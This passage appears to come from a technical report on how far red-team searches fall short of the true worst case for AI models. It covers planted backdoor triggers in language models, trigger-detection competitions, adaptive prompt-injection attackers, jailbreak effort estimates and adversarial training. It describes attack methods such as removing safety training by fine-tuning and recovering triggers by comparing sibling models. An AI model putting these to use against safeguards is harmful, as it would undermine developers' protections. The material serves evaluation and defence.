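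Bogdanov and colleagues show that even without planting, honestly trained networks in their class contain pairs of inputs with nearly the same output that no efficient algorithm can find. The underlying difficulty also appears in the problem of splitting $n$ random numbers into two groups with nearly equal totals. Without anyone planting it, a split almost certainly exists that brings the difference down to roughly $2^{-n}$, but the best known efficient algorithm reaches only about $2^{-c(\log n)^2}$ for some constant $c$. For a million numbers, the exponents are $-1{,}000{,}000$ and about $-400c$. This is only weak evidence about language models, because two inputs with nearly the same output are very different from a prompt that draws out instructions for a weapon.

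A prompt that no search can find can still do serious harm if someone knows it without having searched for it, and a red team's failure to find it then provides no protection. The firm in the loan example can sell altered applications to any number of customers. If the bank finds and blocks some of them, the firm can make more, and in the construction that works on any classifier, seeing old triggers doesn't enable anyone else to make new ones.

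Users might also find a bad prompt by accident. Suppose one in ten billion ordinary prompts draws a catastrophic answer. A red team that tests a million prompts from the same distribution has a 0.01% chance of seeing one, but a service that receives a billion prompts a day would produce about 36 a year. Accidents are much less of a concern for cryptographic backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues note that triggers must be vanishingly rare in ordinary data, since otherwise the model's accuracy would suffer and reveal the backdoor. The risk of accidents comes mainly from ordinary failures that are too rare for a red team to see but still occur across a large population of users.

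### True maximum or reachable maximum

These replies suggest a target other than the true maximum. The *reachable maximum*, $M_{\mathcal{A}}$, is the highest harm score that some attacker in a stated class $\mathcal{A}$ has a realistic chance, say at least 1%, of reaching. The class specifies what the attackers know, what access they have and how much they can spend. In the example with one hidden prompt, the true maximum is 1, but the reachable maximum is 0 for outsiders with a feasible budget. If the class includes one person who knows the prompt, it rises to 1, although the model hasn't changed.

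Bogdanov and colleagues use a similar comparison to define the strength of a backdoor. They divide the smallest output difference that an efficient outsider can achieve by the largest one that the key-holder's pairs produce. A ratio above 1 means that the key gives an advantage, and in their networks the ratio can be exponentially large. If outsiders had unlimited computation, the ratio could never exceed 1, because they could find the key by exhaustive search.

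The reachable maximum is usually the more sensible target for a developer that trains its own model and controls who can change the weights, because it excludes prompts that would matter only to an attacker with impossible resources. But the developer has to choose the class of attackers honestly. If it publishes the weights, for example, the class should include people who will attack the model years later with better methods.

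A failed search doesn't bound the reachable maximum either, since another attacker in the class may succeed where the red team failed. The cryptographic theorems cover every efficient attacker, but only for models with a special structure. For an ordinary language model, the developer has to estimate how much better other attackers would do than the red team. The bank in the loan example cannot use the reachable maximum as its target unless it trusts the firm, because the firm belongs in the class of attackers and may already hold the key.

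## Measured gaps where the worst case is known

Researchers can judge how far a search falls short only if they know the true maximum, or at least one very bad prompt. They have set up such cases by limiting the attacker to a set of inputs small enough to test completely, analysing small networks exactly, or planting a failure for others to find.

### Text classifiers tested on every allowed change

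Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, trained small neural networks to classify short texts, either labelling film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) as positive or negative or sorting AG News articles into four topics. The attacker could swap up to three characters or words on SST and up to two on AG News. Each character had only one permitted replacement, a neighbouring key on the keyboard, and each word could change only to a listed synonym.

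These rules make the set of inputs small enough that Huang and colleagues could run the classifiers on every one. One review has 26 letters, so there are $26 + 325 + 2{,}600 = 2{,}951$ ways to put one, two or three typos in it. The largest set for any SST review was 1,436,026 versions with typos and 5,136 with synonyms. For AG News the largest was 260,282, and allowing a third typo would have taken too much computation.

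They compared the results with HotFlip, a search that uses gradients to choose swaps, much as GCG does. The harm score is 1 if the classifier gets the text wrong and 0 otherwise. The gap for a single text is 1 if a successful change exists but HotFlip finds none, and 0 otherwise. The average gap over all the texts is the accuracy under HotFlip minus the accuracy under exhaustive testing.

The table gives results for four kinds of training. Normal training uses the original texts, adversarial training adds the changes HotFlip finds, and data augmentation adds random changes. Verifiable training uses interval bound propagation, a method for proving limits on a network's output. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies. A text is "breakable" if the classifier gets the original right but some allowed change makes it fail.

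| Task | Training | Accuracy, no changes | Accuracy under HotFlip | Accuracy under exhaustive testing | Gap, in points | Breakable texts HotFlip found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, characters | Normal | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 26.2 | 62% |
| | Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% | 49.1 | 8% |
| | Data augmentation | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% | 24.1 | 64% |
| | Verifiable | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 0.0 | 100% |
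| SST, words | Normal | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% | 1.5 | 90% |
| | Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% | 2.2 | 79% |
| | Data augmentation | 85.4% | 72.7% | 71.6% | 1.1 | 92% |
| | Verifiable | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% | 0.7 | 87% |
| AG News, characters | Normal | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% | 10.3 | 58% |
| | Adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% | 3.9 | 56% |
| | Data augmentation | 88.4% | 77.5% | 72.0% | 5.5 | 66% |
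| | Verifiable | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.0 | 100% |

On SST characters, a developer who saw only the HotFlip results would have slightly preferred the adversarially trained classifier (74.9%) to the verifiably trained one (73.1%). Exhaustive testing lowered the first figure to 25.8% and left the second unchanged. Some of the changes HotFlip missed were very simple. In the 26-letter review, a typo in the word "seen" reversed the verdict, and trying every single-letter typo would have taken 26 tests.

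### Why one gap was 49 points and another 2

The gap is the share of texts that are breakable multiplied by the share of those that the search misses. For the adversarially trained classifiers, typos could break 53.2% of SST texts and HotFlip missed 92% of those, a gap of 49 percentage points. Synonyms could break only 10.4% of texts and HotFlip missed 21% of those, a gap of 2 points. The synonym gap could not have exceeded 10.4 points even if HotFlip had missed every breakable text.

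Huang and colleagues point to the size of the search space, which probably explains part of the difference. A search is less likely to miss the worst case among a few thousand versions than among a million. But size can't be the whole explanation, because HotFlip's success on SST ranged from 8% to 100% across the four classifiers, even though the typo sets were the same for all of them.

Training against HotFlip seems to have greatly reduced the share of failures it could find. On SST characters, HotFlip found 62% of the breakable texts for the normal classifier but only 8% for the one trained against it. Adversarial training raised accuracy by 38 points when measured with HotFlip, but by less than 16 points against the true worst case. Most of the apparent gain came from remaining failures that HotFlip no longer found.

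The same recipe worked better on AG News. HotFlip's share barely changed, and the true accuracy rose by 16.5 points, more than the 10.1-point rise measured with HotFlip. The experiment doesn't show why. One possible reason is that the AG News classifiers were trained against up to three swaps but tested against only two. The texts and the task also differed.

### Image networks with an exact answer

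For small networks, a solver can find the worst-case change to an image, even though testing every possible change to its pixels is impossible. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, did this for networks that classify handwritten digits. They wrote each network as a set of linear constraints, with a yes-or-no variable for every rectified linear unit that could be either on or off. Given enough time, the solver either finds a change to the image that causes a mistake or proves that none exists.

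This was feasible because small changes to an image leave most units in the same state. In one network with 4,804 units, only about 121 could switch for an average image. Checking a whole test set took about ten hours on eight processors.

They compared the solver with projected gradient descent, a search that repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises the loss while keeping the change within the permitted limit. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The table covers the networks for which the solver gave a definite answer for every test image.

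| Network | Permitted change per pixel | Error, no attack | Error found by the attack | True error | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 0.27 |
| Fully connected, adversarially trained | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 0.71 |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 1.14 |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 3.09 |
| Convolutional | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 9.76 |

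The gap grows with the size of the permitted change. The larger search space isn't the only cause, because the four convolutional networks had the same design but each was trained separately for its own limit.

Tjeng and colleagues ran the attack from a single random start on each image to see which failures it missed. It usually succeeded when a small change was enough to cause a mistake, but failed far more often when the smallest successful change was close to the limit, probably because few starting points lead to such a change. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a network trained to have its failures just inside the limit would appear robust when tested with this attack but still be vulnerable.

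On larger networks, the solver sometimes ran out of time and could only narrow the true error to a range. For a network for colour photographs, with 107,496 units, the range was 77.29% to 77.60%, and the attack had found 76.52%. For one digit network, the range was 14.4% to 30.8% and the attack had found 11.5%, so the gap could be anywhere from about 3 to 19 percentage points.

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured how much larger an attack's changes to an image were than the smallest changes that would make a network misread a digit as another chosen digit. They first ran a strong gradient attack, then used Reluplex, a verifier by Katz and colleagues, to search for smaller changes until it proved, to a set precision, that none existed. They tested ten images, with nine wrong labels each, on a network with fewer than 100 hidden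 units.

When the size of a change was its largest effect on any pixel, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases on the normally trained network and 81 on an adversarially trained version. In both sets of finished cases, the smallest successful change was on average about 12% smaller than the one the attack had found. The attack therefore came fairly close to the smallest successful change, at least in the cases Reluplex could finish.

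Some misses were well above the average. For one digit on the adversarially trained network, the smallest successful changes were 21% to 47% smaller than the attack's. In the worst cases, the attack had started in the wrong direction and ended in a local optimum. Taking random steps before starting the attack didn't help much. When the attack did badly for one wrong label, it often did badly for others on the same image, so consistent results from repeated attacks are only weak evidence that they are close to the true worst case.

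The attack also estimated the effect of adversarial training well in this experiment. In the 35 cases that finished on both networks, the average true distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, and the attack's average estimate rose from 0.042 to 0.18. Both increased by a factor of just over four, whereas HotFlip overstated the gain on SST characters by more than a factor of two. Gradients may be more reliable for images because a search can change a pixel slightly but has to replace a letter entirely.

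### Language models with planted triggers

Exhaustive testing and exact solvers are out of reach for language models, so researchers plant a bad prompt and see whether a search finds it or something worse. If $x^*$ is the planted prompt, then the true maximum is at least $h(x^*)$, and

$$M - m \;\ge\; h(x^*) - m.$$

The planted prompt gives a minimum size for the gap. If the search finds something worse than the planted prompt, this minimum is negative and the test doesn't show how much further the search could have gone.

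*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at the SaTML conference. The organisers trained five copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests, and planted in each a secret string that unlocks harmful answers when added to a request. Teams looked for strings of 5 to 15 tokens that would make the answers as harmful as possible. The organisers measured harm with a reward model, a program that gives less safe answers lower scores. They scored the 12 submissions on 2,300 requests that they had kept private.

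Summed over the five models, the average scores were 12.0 with no string, −37.7 with the planted strings and −33.4 with the best team's strings. The best team's strings therefore lowered the total by about 91% as much as the planted strings did. The second team reached 84% and the third 65%, while the last team did slightly worse than no string. The table shows the best result any team achieved on each model.

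| Model | No string | Planted string | Best submitted string | Share of the planted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | 66% |
| 2 | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | 98% |
| 3 | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | 123% |
| 5 | 1.8 | −7.5 | −7.3 | 98% |

The best results on model 1 and model 2 both scored −7.0. The result on model 2 was almost as harmful as the planted string, while the one on model 1 was 5 points short, and this difference could not be determined from the score alone.

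On model 4, one team recovered the planted string exactly, scoring −5.2, and could reasonably have believed it had found the worst case. The winning team found a string that shared no tokens with the planted one and scored −7.1. (The leaderboard also lists a third team at −6.0, although the report's text credits only the winners with beating the planted string.) The planted score is therefore a lower bound on how bad the worst case is for every model, and the true gaps may be larger than the table suggests.

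The two leading teams also had an advantage that a red team would usually lack, because they could compare five models trained from the same base model. They guessed that the tokens in a planted string would have changed most in training. By comparing the models, the winners cut the 32,001 possible tokens to between 33 and 62 for four models, and to 480 for model 1. Rando and colleagues note that a defender is unlikely to have several such models in practice.

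### When the search finds a different trigger

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge separated making a model misbehave from finding the prompts that someone planted. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the challenge's design. The organisers trained a model to produce 100 harmful target strings, with ten planted triggers for each. Contestants saw all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80.

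*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) reports that no team identified the planted triggers, even though the teams' own triggers could produce every target. One of the competition's two measures compared the model's output with the target on a scale from 0 to 1, and the winning team scored 0.987 using a tuned version of GCG. The other measure, recall, compared the submitted triggers with the planted ones. The winners' recall was 0.167, and random sentences of a similar kind score between 0.14 and 0.17 because some words match by chance.

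The winners' gap was almost zero for a red team that only wants to know how badly the model can behave. But their search would barely help a developer remove the planted triggers, because blocking the strings it found would leave the planted ones working.

Straznickas and colleagues also found out why this type of search has trouble recovering planted triggers. When they started GCG at the planted triggers, it stayed there in about a third of cases and otherwise moved to a nearby string that made the target more likely. Most of the planted triggers therefore scored lower than a nearby string, so a search for the highest score would tend to miss them.

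The same model could also look safe under a weaker search. Every target had working triggers by design, yet in the comparison by Maloyan and colleagues the public GCG code scored 0.068 and three other standard methods scored below 0.06. A red team using any of these methods would have seen very few of the targets, even though a tuned version of GCG could make the model produce nearly all of them.

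### More recent tests

The networks that researchers solved exactly are tiny by current standards, and the classifiers of Huang and colleagues had a single convolutional layer. Llama 2 was released in 2023, and the models in the Trojan Detection Challenge had 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that planted triggers are harder to recover in larger models, but does not test this.

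In 2026, researchers have mostly looked for signs of a planted trigger inside the model instead of relying on its answers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a test on a 7-billion-parameter model that repeats a hostile sentence when a prompt opens with a particular deployment tag. The method ranked a group of prompts about deployment highest, but none of them set off the behaviour. For a second model, whose trigger was a passage of Shakespeare, the method found the general theme of archaic role-play, but again no prompt on its list worked. A red team that only scored these prompts would have missed both backdoors, although a person who read them might have guessed what to try next.

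*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) sets a strict test for methods that read triggers from a model's weights. A method succeeds only if its first choice is one of the trigger's tokens. The test models also contain decoys, phrases that share some of the trigger's wording but lead to honest behaviour. In the paper's worked example, the method had no information about the trigger but ranked one of the trigger's four tokens first out of 49,152. An auditor would still have to guess the other three, though that may not take long.

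The largest test in this group evaluated Trigger in the Haystack, a Microsoft scanner that tries to extract memorised training examples from a model and looks for recurring strings in them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. On a harder task, where the backdoor made models write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models. It may also miss triggers that depend on context, or triggers in models trained to ignore strings that only resemble the trigger.

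### Using planted failures to interpret a clean result

With planted failures, a developer can estimate how likely a search is to find a failure that exists. The Microsoft scanner found 36 of 41, or 88%. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a backdoor of this kind. If the scanner misses 12% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm, a clean scan lowers that chance to

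$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.12}{0.5 \times 0.12 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 11\%.$$

The calculation assumes that the scanner is as likely to find a real failure as a planted one. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, which proposed a similar test for image networks, calls planted failures a basic sanity check and cautions that real bugs may not resemble them. Planted failures may well be easier to find. The SaTML organisers, for instance, poisoned a quarter of the training data to make sure their triggers were strong.

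A detection rate can also go out of date when the model changes. Huang and colleagues measured that HotFlip found 62% of the texts breakable by typos on the normally trained SST classifier, but only 8% after adversarial training. A developer who trains a model on a red team's findings therefore needs to plant new failures in the trained model and measure the detection rate again.

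## How stronger attackers raise the found maximum

The detection rate also depends on the attacker. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, for example, it differed between the public and tuned versions of GCG. A stronger attacker can raise the found maximum without changing the true maximum, which is fixed for a given model and prompt set.

Published defences often look strong only because the attacks on them were weak. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

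### What makes one attacker stronger than another

Some attackers see only the model's answers. Others also see the probability the model gave each token, so they can tell when a harmful answer has become slightly more likely, even while the model still refuses. An attacker with the weights can compute gradients to search for prompts, as GCG does, or retrain the model instead. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) removed the safety training from 22 open models, in most cases with about 1,500 harmful examples. If a developer publishes a model's weights, a low found maximum over prompts is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe from misuse.

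An adaptive attacker plans each attempt using earlier answers or what it knows about the defence. A skilled attacker has better ideas about what to try. An attacker with more computation can make more attempts and think more about each one.

The number of turns, meaning messages the attacker may send in one conversation, works differently because it changes the prompt set $X$. If $X$ contains only single messages, allowing ten-message conversations enlarges it, so the true maximum may rise along with the found maximum.

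There is no single ranking of attackers that holds for every model. If $k$ attackers search the same prompt set on the same model, their joint found maximum is

$$m_{\text{pool}} = \max(m_1, \dots, m_k),$$

so adding an attacker can never lower it. But replacing one attacker with another that does better on average can lower it on a particular model.

### Fifteen rounds instead of one

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the ICML conference, measured what an attacker gains from further attempts. It has 21 scenarios in which a language model does a job under a rule, such as drafting replies to support tickets without revealing a referral code. The attacker, another language model, writes part of what the defending model reads, and a program checks the defending model's output for violations. After a failed attack, the attacker sees the reply and tries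 again, up to 15 times. The defending model starts afresh each time, so every attempt is a single prompt from the same prompt set.

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models, including itself, five times per scenario, for a total of 945 contests. The table shows, for each defending model, the share of contests that attackers had won after a given number of rounds.

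| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

A red team that stopped after one round would have reported three almost perfect models. Fifteen rounds may not be enough either, since the last five added 23 successes. (Formulas exist for extending such a curve, with assumptions of their own.)

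Part of the rise comes from attackers using the results of earlier attempts, not just from making more attempts. On three of the scenarios, Jain and colleagues gave attackers 15 attempts, either with or without a record of their earlier attempts and the replies to them. Attackers with the record won 13 of 36 contests, and attackers without it won none. Two of the 13 wins are debatable because the defending model approved code that the attacker had actually repaired, but 11 to 0 is still a clear difference. With the record, Opus won 11 of its 18 contests and GPT-5.4 won only 2 of 18, so some attackers benefit from it much more than others.

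*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, found a similar advantage. The attacker tried to make a GPT-5-series model break its developer's instructions, for example by revealing a PIN. It either made independent attempts or worked in sequence, reading the result of each attempt before writing the next. Both approaches succeeded more often as the number of queries grew, but working in sequence did better for the same number of queries, particularly when that number was large.

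Adaptivity was useless in the earlier counting argument about one hidden prompt because every failure looked the same. These experiments suggest that the failures of real models differ in ways a good attacker can use.

Longer conversations can make the attacker's job harder, though. In another test by Jain and colleagues, an Opus attacker won 57.4% of contests when the defending model's memory was cleared each round and 31.5% when the model retained the earlier rounds. With instructions written for an ongoing conversation, the attacker won only 14.8% against the model that retained them. The true maximum can't have fallen, because the attacker could still have opened with any message that worked on a model with no memory. The attacker was less likely to find such a message, perhaps because the defending model could detect a pattern of manipulation.

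### Choosing the attacker

In total, Opus won 53 of its 315 contests as the attacker, Gemini 38 and GPT-5.4 17. These totals are a poor guide to particular weaknesses. Jain and colleagues ran 20 further contests per attacker-defender pair on a scenario in which forged authority can get a research paper accepted. With Gemini defending, GPT-5.4 won none of its 20 contests, Opus won 11, and Gemini, attacking itself, won 15. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4's success rate runs from 0% to 16%. That is a reasonable estimate for GPT-5.4, but it greatly understates the risk from the other two attackers.

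The software around the attacking model also affects how often its attacks succeed. Jain and colleagues held a competition in which every team built its attacker on the same open model, gpt-oss-20b. The teams chose how to prompt the model and what to let it remember, and their success rates still differed by up to 23.3 percentage points.

Using several attackers helps less than the number of successful inputs suggests. Jain and colleagues report that three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone. But the three also had three times as many contests, and no two successful inputs were identical, so the pooled count is just the sum of the separate counts. The number of scenarios with at least one success is more informative. Pooling left that number at 7 of 21 when Opus was defending, and raised it from 8 to 9 for GPT-5.4 and from 9 to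 12 for Gemini. These counts are rough because each attacker-defender pair had only five contests per scenario.

### A red-teamer trained for the job

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to find prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material a model reads while working, such as a web page or an email. The company trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 against a range of defending models, using roughly as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model.

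Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a 2025 competition in which people had written prompt injections, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5, writing a single attack with no access to the target, did about as well as the people. It did better when it could try out drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human red-teamers in 13%. With only the human results, GPT-5.1 would have looked far safer than it was.

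The two GPT-5.5 results show how much access helps by itself, since the attacking model was the same in both. Training helped separately, as GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 even with the same number of test queries.

A red team that compares its tools on easy goals will learn little about which is more likely to find the worst case. When GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red each attacked a coding agent on ten data-theft tasks, they made similar progress on the easier ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red succeeded at harder ones.

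Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every respect, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it doesn't try. The comparison used a fixed set of scenarios, so people had little chance to show this advantage. GPT-Red has also had less training on long conversations, images and getting models to answer forbidden requests. Its results on prompt injection are therefore weak evidence of how thoroughly it would search for jailbreaks.

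### Predicting success from the difference in capability

Panfilov and colleagues studied whether an attacker's general ability predicts its success. They retrained 22 attacker models to remove their safety training, because a model that refuses to write attacks looks like a weak attacker. Jain and colleagues used ordinary models and acknowledge that refusals may have limited what their attackers found. Panfilov and colleagues tested their attackers against 29 targets, in more than 600 pairs. For each pair, they tried up to four attack methods on 50 harmful requests, with about 25 attempts per request, and recorded the success rate of the best method.

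As a measure of ability, they used the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to physics. If the attacker scores $a$ and the target $t$, the capability difference is

$$\delta = \operatorname{logit}(a) - \operatorname{logit}(t), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The logit turns a share between 0 and 1 into a number with no upper or lower limit, so a straight line can describe the relation:

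$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{ASR}) = k\,\delta + b.$$

Panfilov and colleagues fitted a separate line for each target. Their median line has $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$. For a target that scores 80% on the test, it predicts the following success rates:

| Attacker's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4% |
| 70% | 15% |
| 80% | 31% |
| 90% | 65% |

A developer that tested this target with only the weakest of these attackers would measure a 4% success rate, although the strongest attacker could get harmful answers to most of the requests.

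The judge inside the attack mattered less than the attacker. When Panfilov and colleagues swapped judges in one attack method, the success rate over all 25 attempts barely changed, but a better judge more often ranked a working prompt first. A better judge therefore reduces the ranking error, $m - h(\hat{x})$, but doesn't help the search find worse prompts.

The line's accuracy depends on how well test scores measure ability. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, possibly because of their safety training. Panfilov and colleagues left these models out of the median line, and they also warn that special training could make a model a much stronger attacker than its score suggests. GPT-Red is probably an example, since it started as GPT-5.5 and its extra training was mostly in attacking.

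In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that capability explains less than 10% of the variation in how well models resist jailbreaks ($R^2 = 0.097$). He attributes improvements in resistance to engineering effort. This is compatible with the fitted lines, because he compares different targets, whereas each line keeps the target fixed and varies the attacker. But it weakens Panfilov's forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models become more capable, because that forecast relies on more capable targets being harder to break.

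### Cost to break

A red team that fails can still make the limited claim that no attacker of this kind succeeded within this budget. To be useful, the claim must specify the attacker's access, skill and budget, the allowed prompts and the definition of success. For example, a developer might report that ten experts who saw only the model's answers worked for 40 hours each, and none got a complete answer to any of eight harmful questions.

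If the red team succeeds, its effort is an estimate of the *cost to break*, the least effort that gives an attacker in a stated class a realistic chance of reaching a given level of harm. The reachable maximum instead measures how much harm attackers in that class can draw out of the model.

The found maximum is a lower bound on the true maximum. Similarly, the time one expert takes to break a model is an upper bound on the least time needed. If one expert takes seven hours, another might know a method that takes ten minutes.

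AISI measures the effort needed to find a jailbreak in hours of expert work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that AISI found vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks, in every system it tested, but that jailbreaks now take far longer to find for some models and kinds of request. Finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took about 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. Davies describes an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, a factor of 42.

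A factor of 42 is a rough estimate if it comes from one search per model. Suppose the experts have a constant chance of success in every minute of searching. If both models were equally hard to break, the search on the newer one would take at least 42 times as long only about $1/(1+42)$, or 2.3%, of the time, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But on the same assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 1.1 to 1,600, so the newer model could be anywhere from slightly to enormously harder to break.

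### Using hours and budgets in safety arguments

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. AISI published an example for misuse safeguards in May 2025. To use red-team hours as evidence in such an argument, a developer also has to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, how skilled they are and how soon they would give up.

Suppose 1,000 people, all as skilled as the red team, want to misuse a model. If 500 of them would persist for 10 minutes but only 20 for 7 hours, raising the time needed to break the model from 10 minutes to 7 hours reduces the number who succeed from about 500 to about 20. The developer could then estimate the number of harmful cases by multiplying 20 by the chance that a jailbreak leads to real harm. The estimate fails if one of the 20 publishes the method, because the other 980 can then copy it.

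Developers often report effort alongside results. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's A100 chip, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. A single A100 would need about 80 years to do this. Readers also need to know what the search found before they can draw conclusions about the model.

For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI reports a "worst-case defender success rate" against multi-turn jailbreaks from its own red-teaming exercises. "Worst-case" can only refer to the attacks in that evaluation.

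The measured effort of an attack also applies only to the version that the red team attacked. According to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* (2026), an article on the news site Yellow, AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request they tested. OpenAI made a fix, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking it. The six hours therefore apply to GPT-5.5 before the fix, and developing a jailbreak afterwards could take longer or about the same time.

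### Why the guarantee expires

A claim about how well a model resists today's attackers can become irrelevant even if the model doesn't change. On Panfilov and colleagues' median line, replacing an attacker that scores 50% with one that scores 90% raises the predicted success rate against the same target from 4% to 65%. They therefore recommend re-testing deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model comes out.

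New kinds of attack can raise the found maximum just as suddenly. OpenAI reports that an early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of prompt injection that succeeded at least 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, which had this weakness before anyone found it.

Automation can make expert hours a poor measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak. In February 2026, two months after publishing its trends report, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a program may need computing time but little expertise.

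Copying a known attack takes even less time. Jain and colleagues replayed the inputs from 62 successful contests without adapting them. The inputs worked again on the same model in 67% of trials and on other models in 12%. The rate for other models varied widely, and attacks found against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials. Publishing an attack can therefore cut the time needed to break the model it came from, and sometimes other models, from hours to seconds.

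A developer that runs the model on its own servers can repeat its tests and fix the problems it finds. OpenAI, for example, plans to continue automated red teaming throughout the deployment of GPT-5.6. A developer that has published the weights can still repeat the tests, but it can't fix or withdraw the copies other people already have.

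## What training against found prompts does and does not guarantee

After a red team finds bad prompts, the developer usually trains the model on them and runs the attack again. The found maximum normally falls, but the true maximum may fall by as much, by less, or not at all.

### One round of adversarial training

A round starts with a model, whose parameters are $\theta_t$, and a batch of $n$ harmful requests. For each request $r$, the attacker searches the allowed prompts $X(r)$ and returns the worst one it finds, $\hat{x}_r$. The developer then computes the gradient of that prompt's harm score, which shows how the score would respond to a small change in each parameter, and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the average score:

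$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r} \nabla_\theta h_\theta(\hat{x}_r)\Big|_{\theta=\theta_t}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The next round needs a new search, because the prompts that were worst for the old model may not be worst for the new one. Developers of language models often use reinforcement learning instead, and reward the model when it behaves well on an attacker's prompt, but they still train only on prompts that the attacker found.

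Over many rounds, the procedure lowers the found maximum $m$. Since $m$ is a lower bound on the true maximum $M$, lowering it to 0.05 shows only that this attacker no longer finds a worse prompt.

A model can also score well by becoming useless. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small image networks against a strong attack, the networks ended up giving every image the same label. A language model that refuses every request would have a true maximum of zero. Wallace and colleagues therefore reward the models under attack by GPT-Red both for resisting the attack and for completing their original task, and they test separately for needless refusals.

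### The accounting identity

Let $G = M - m$ be the gap, and let the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for before and after training. Then $M_0 = m_0 + G_0$ and $M_1 = m_1 + G_1$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$M_0 - M_1 = (m_0 - m_1) - (G_1 - G_0).$$

The true improvement equals the measured improvement minus the growth of the gap. This holds for any model, attacker and training method, because it follows from the definition of the gap.

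Suppose the highest score a search finds falls from 0.90 before training to 0.05 afterwards, a measured improvement of 0.85. The red team can't tell from these two scores whether the true maximum also fell. If it fell from 0.95 to 0.10, the gap stayed at 0.05 and the whole improvement is real. If it is still 0.95, the gap grew from 0.05 to 0.90 and the worst case did not improve at all.

On the film reviews with typos, accuracy after adversarial training was 74.9% when measured with HotFlip and 25.8% under exhaustive testing. Training raised the HotFlip figure by 38.4 points, but 22.9 of those points came from the gap growing, so true worst-case accuracy rose by 15.5 points. The gap can also shrink, as it did on AG News, and then the true improvement is larger than the measured one.

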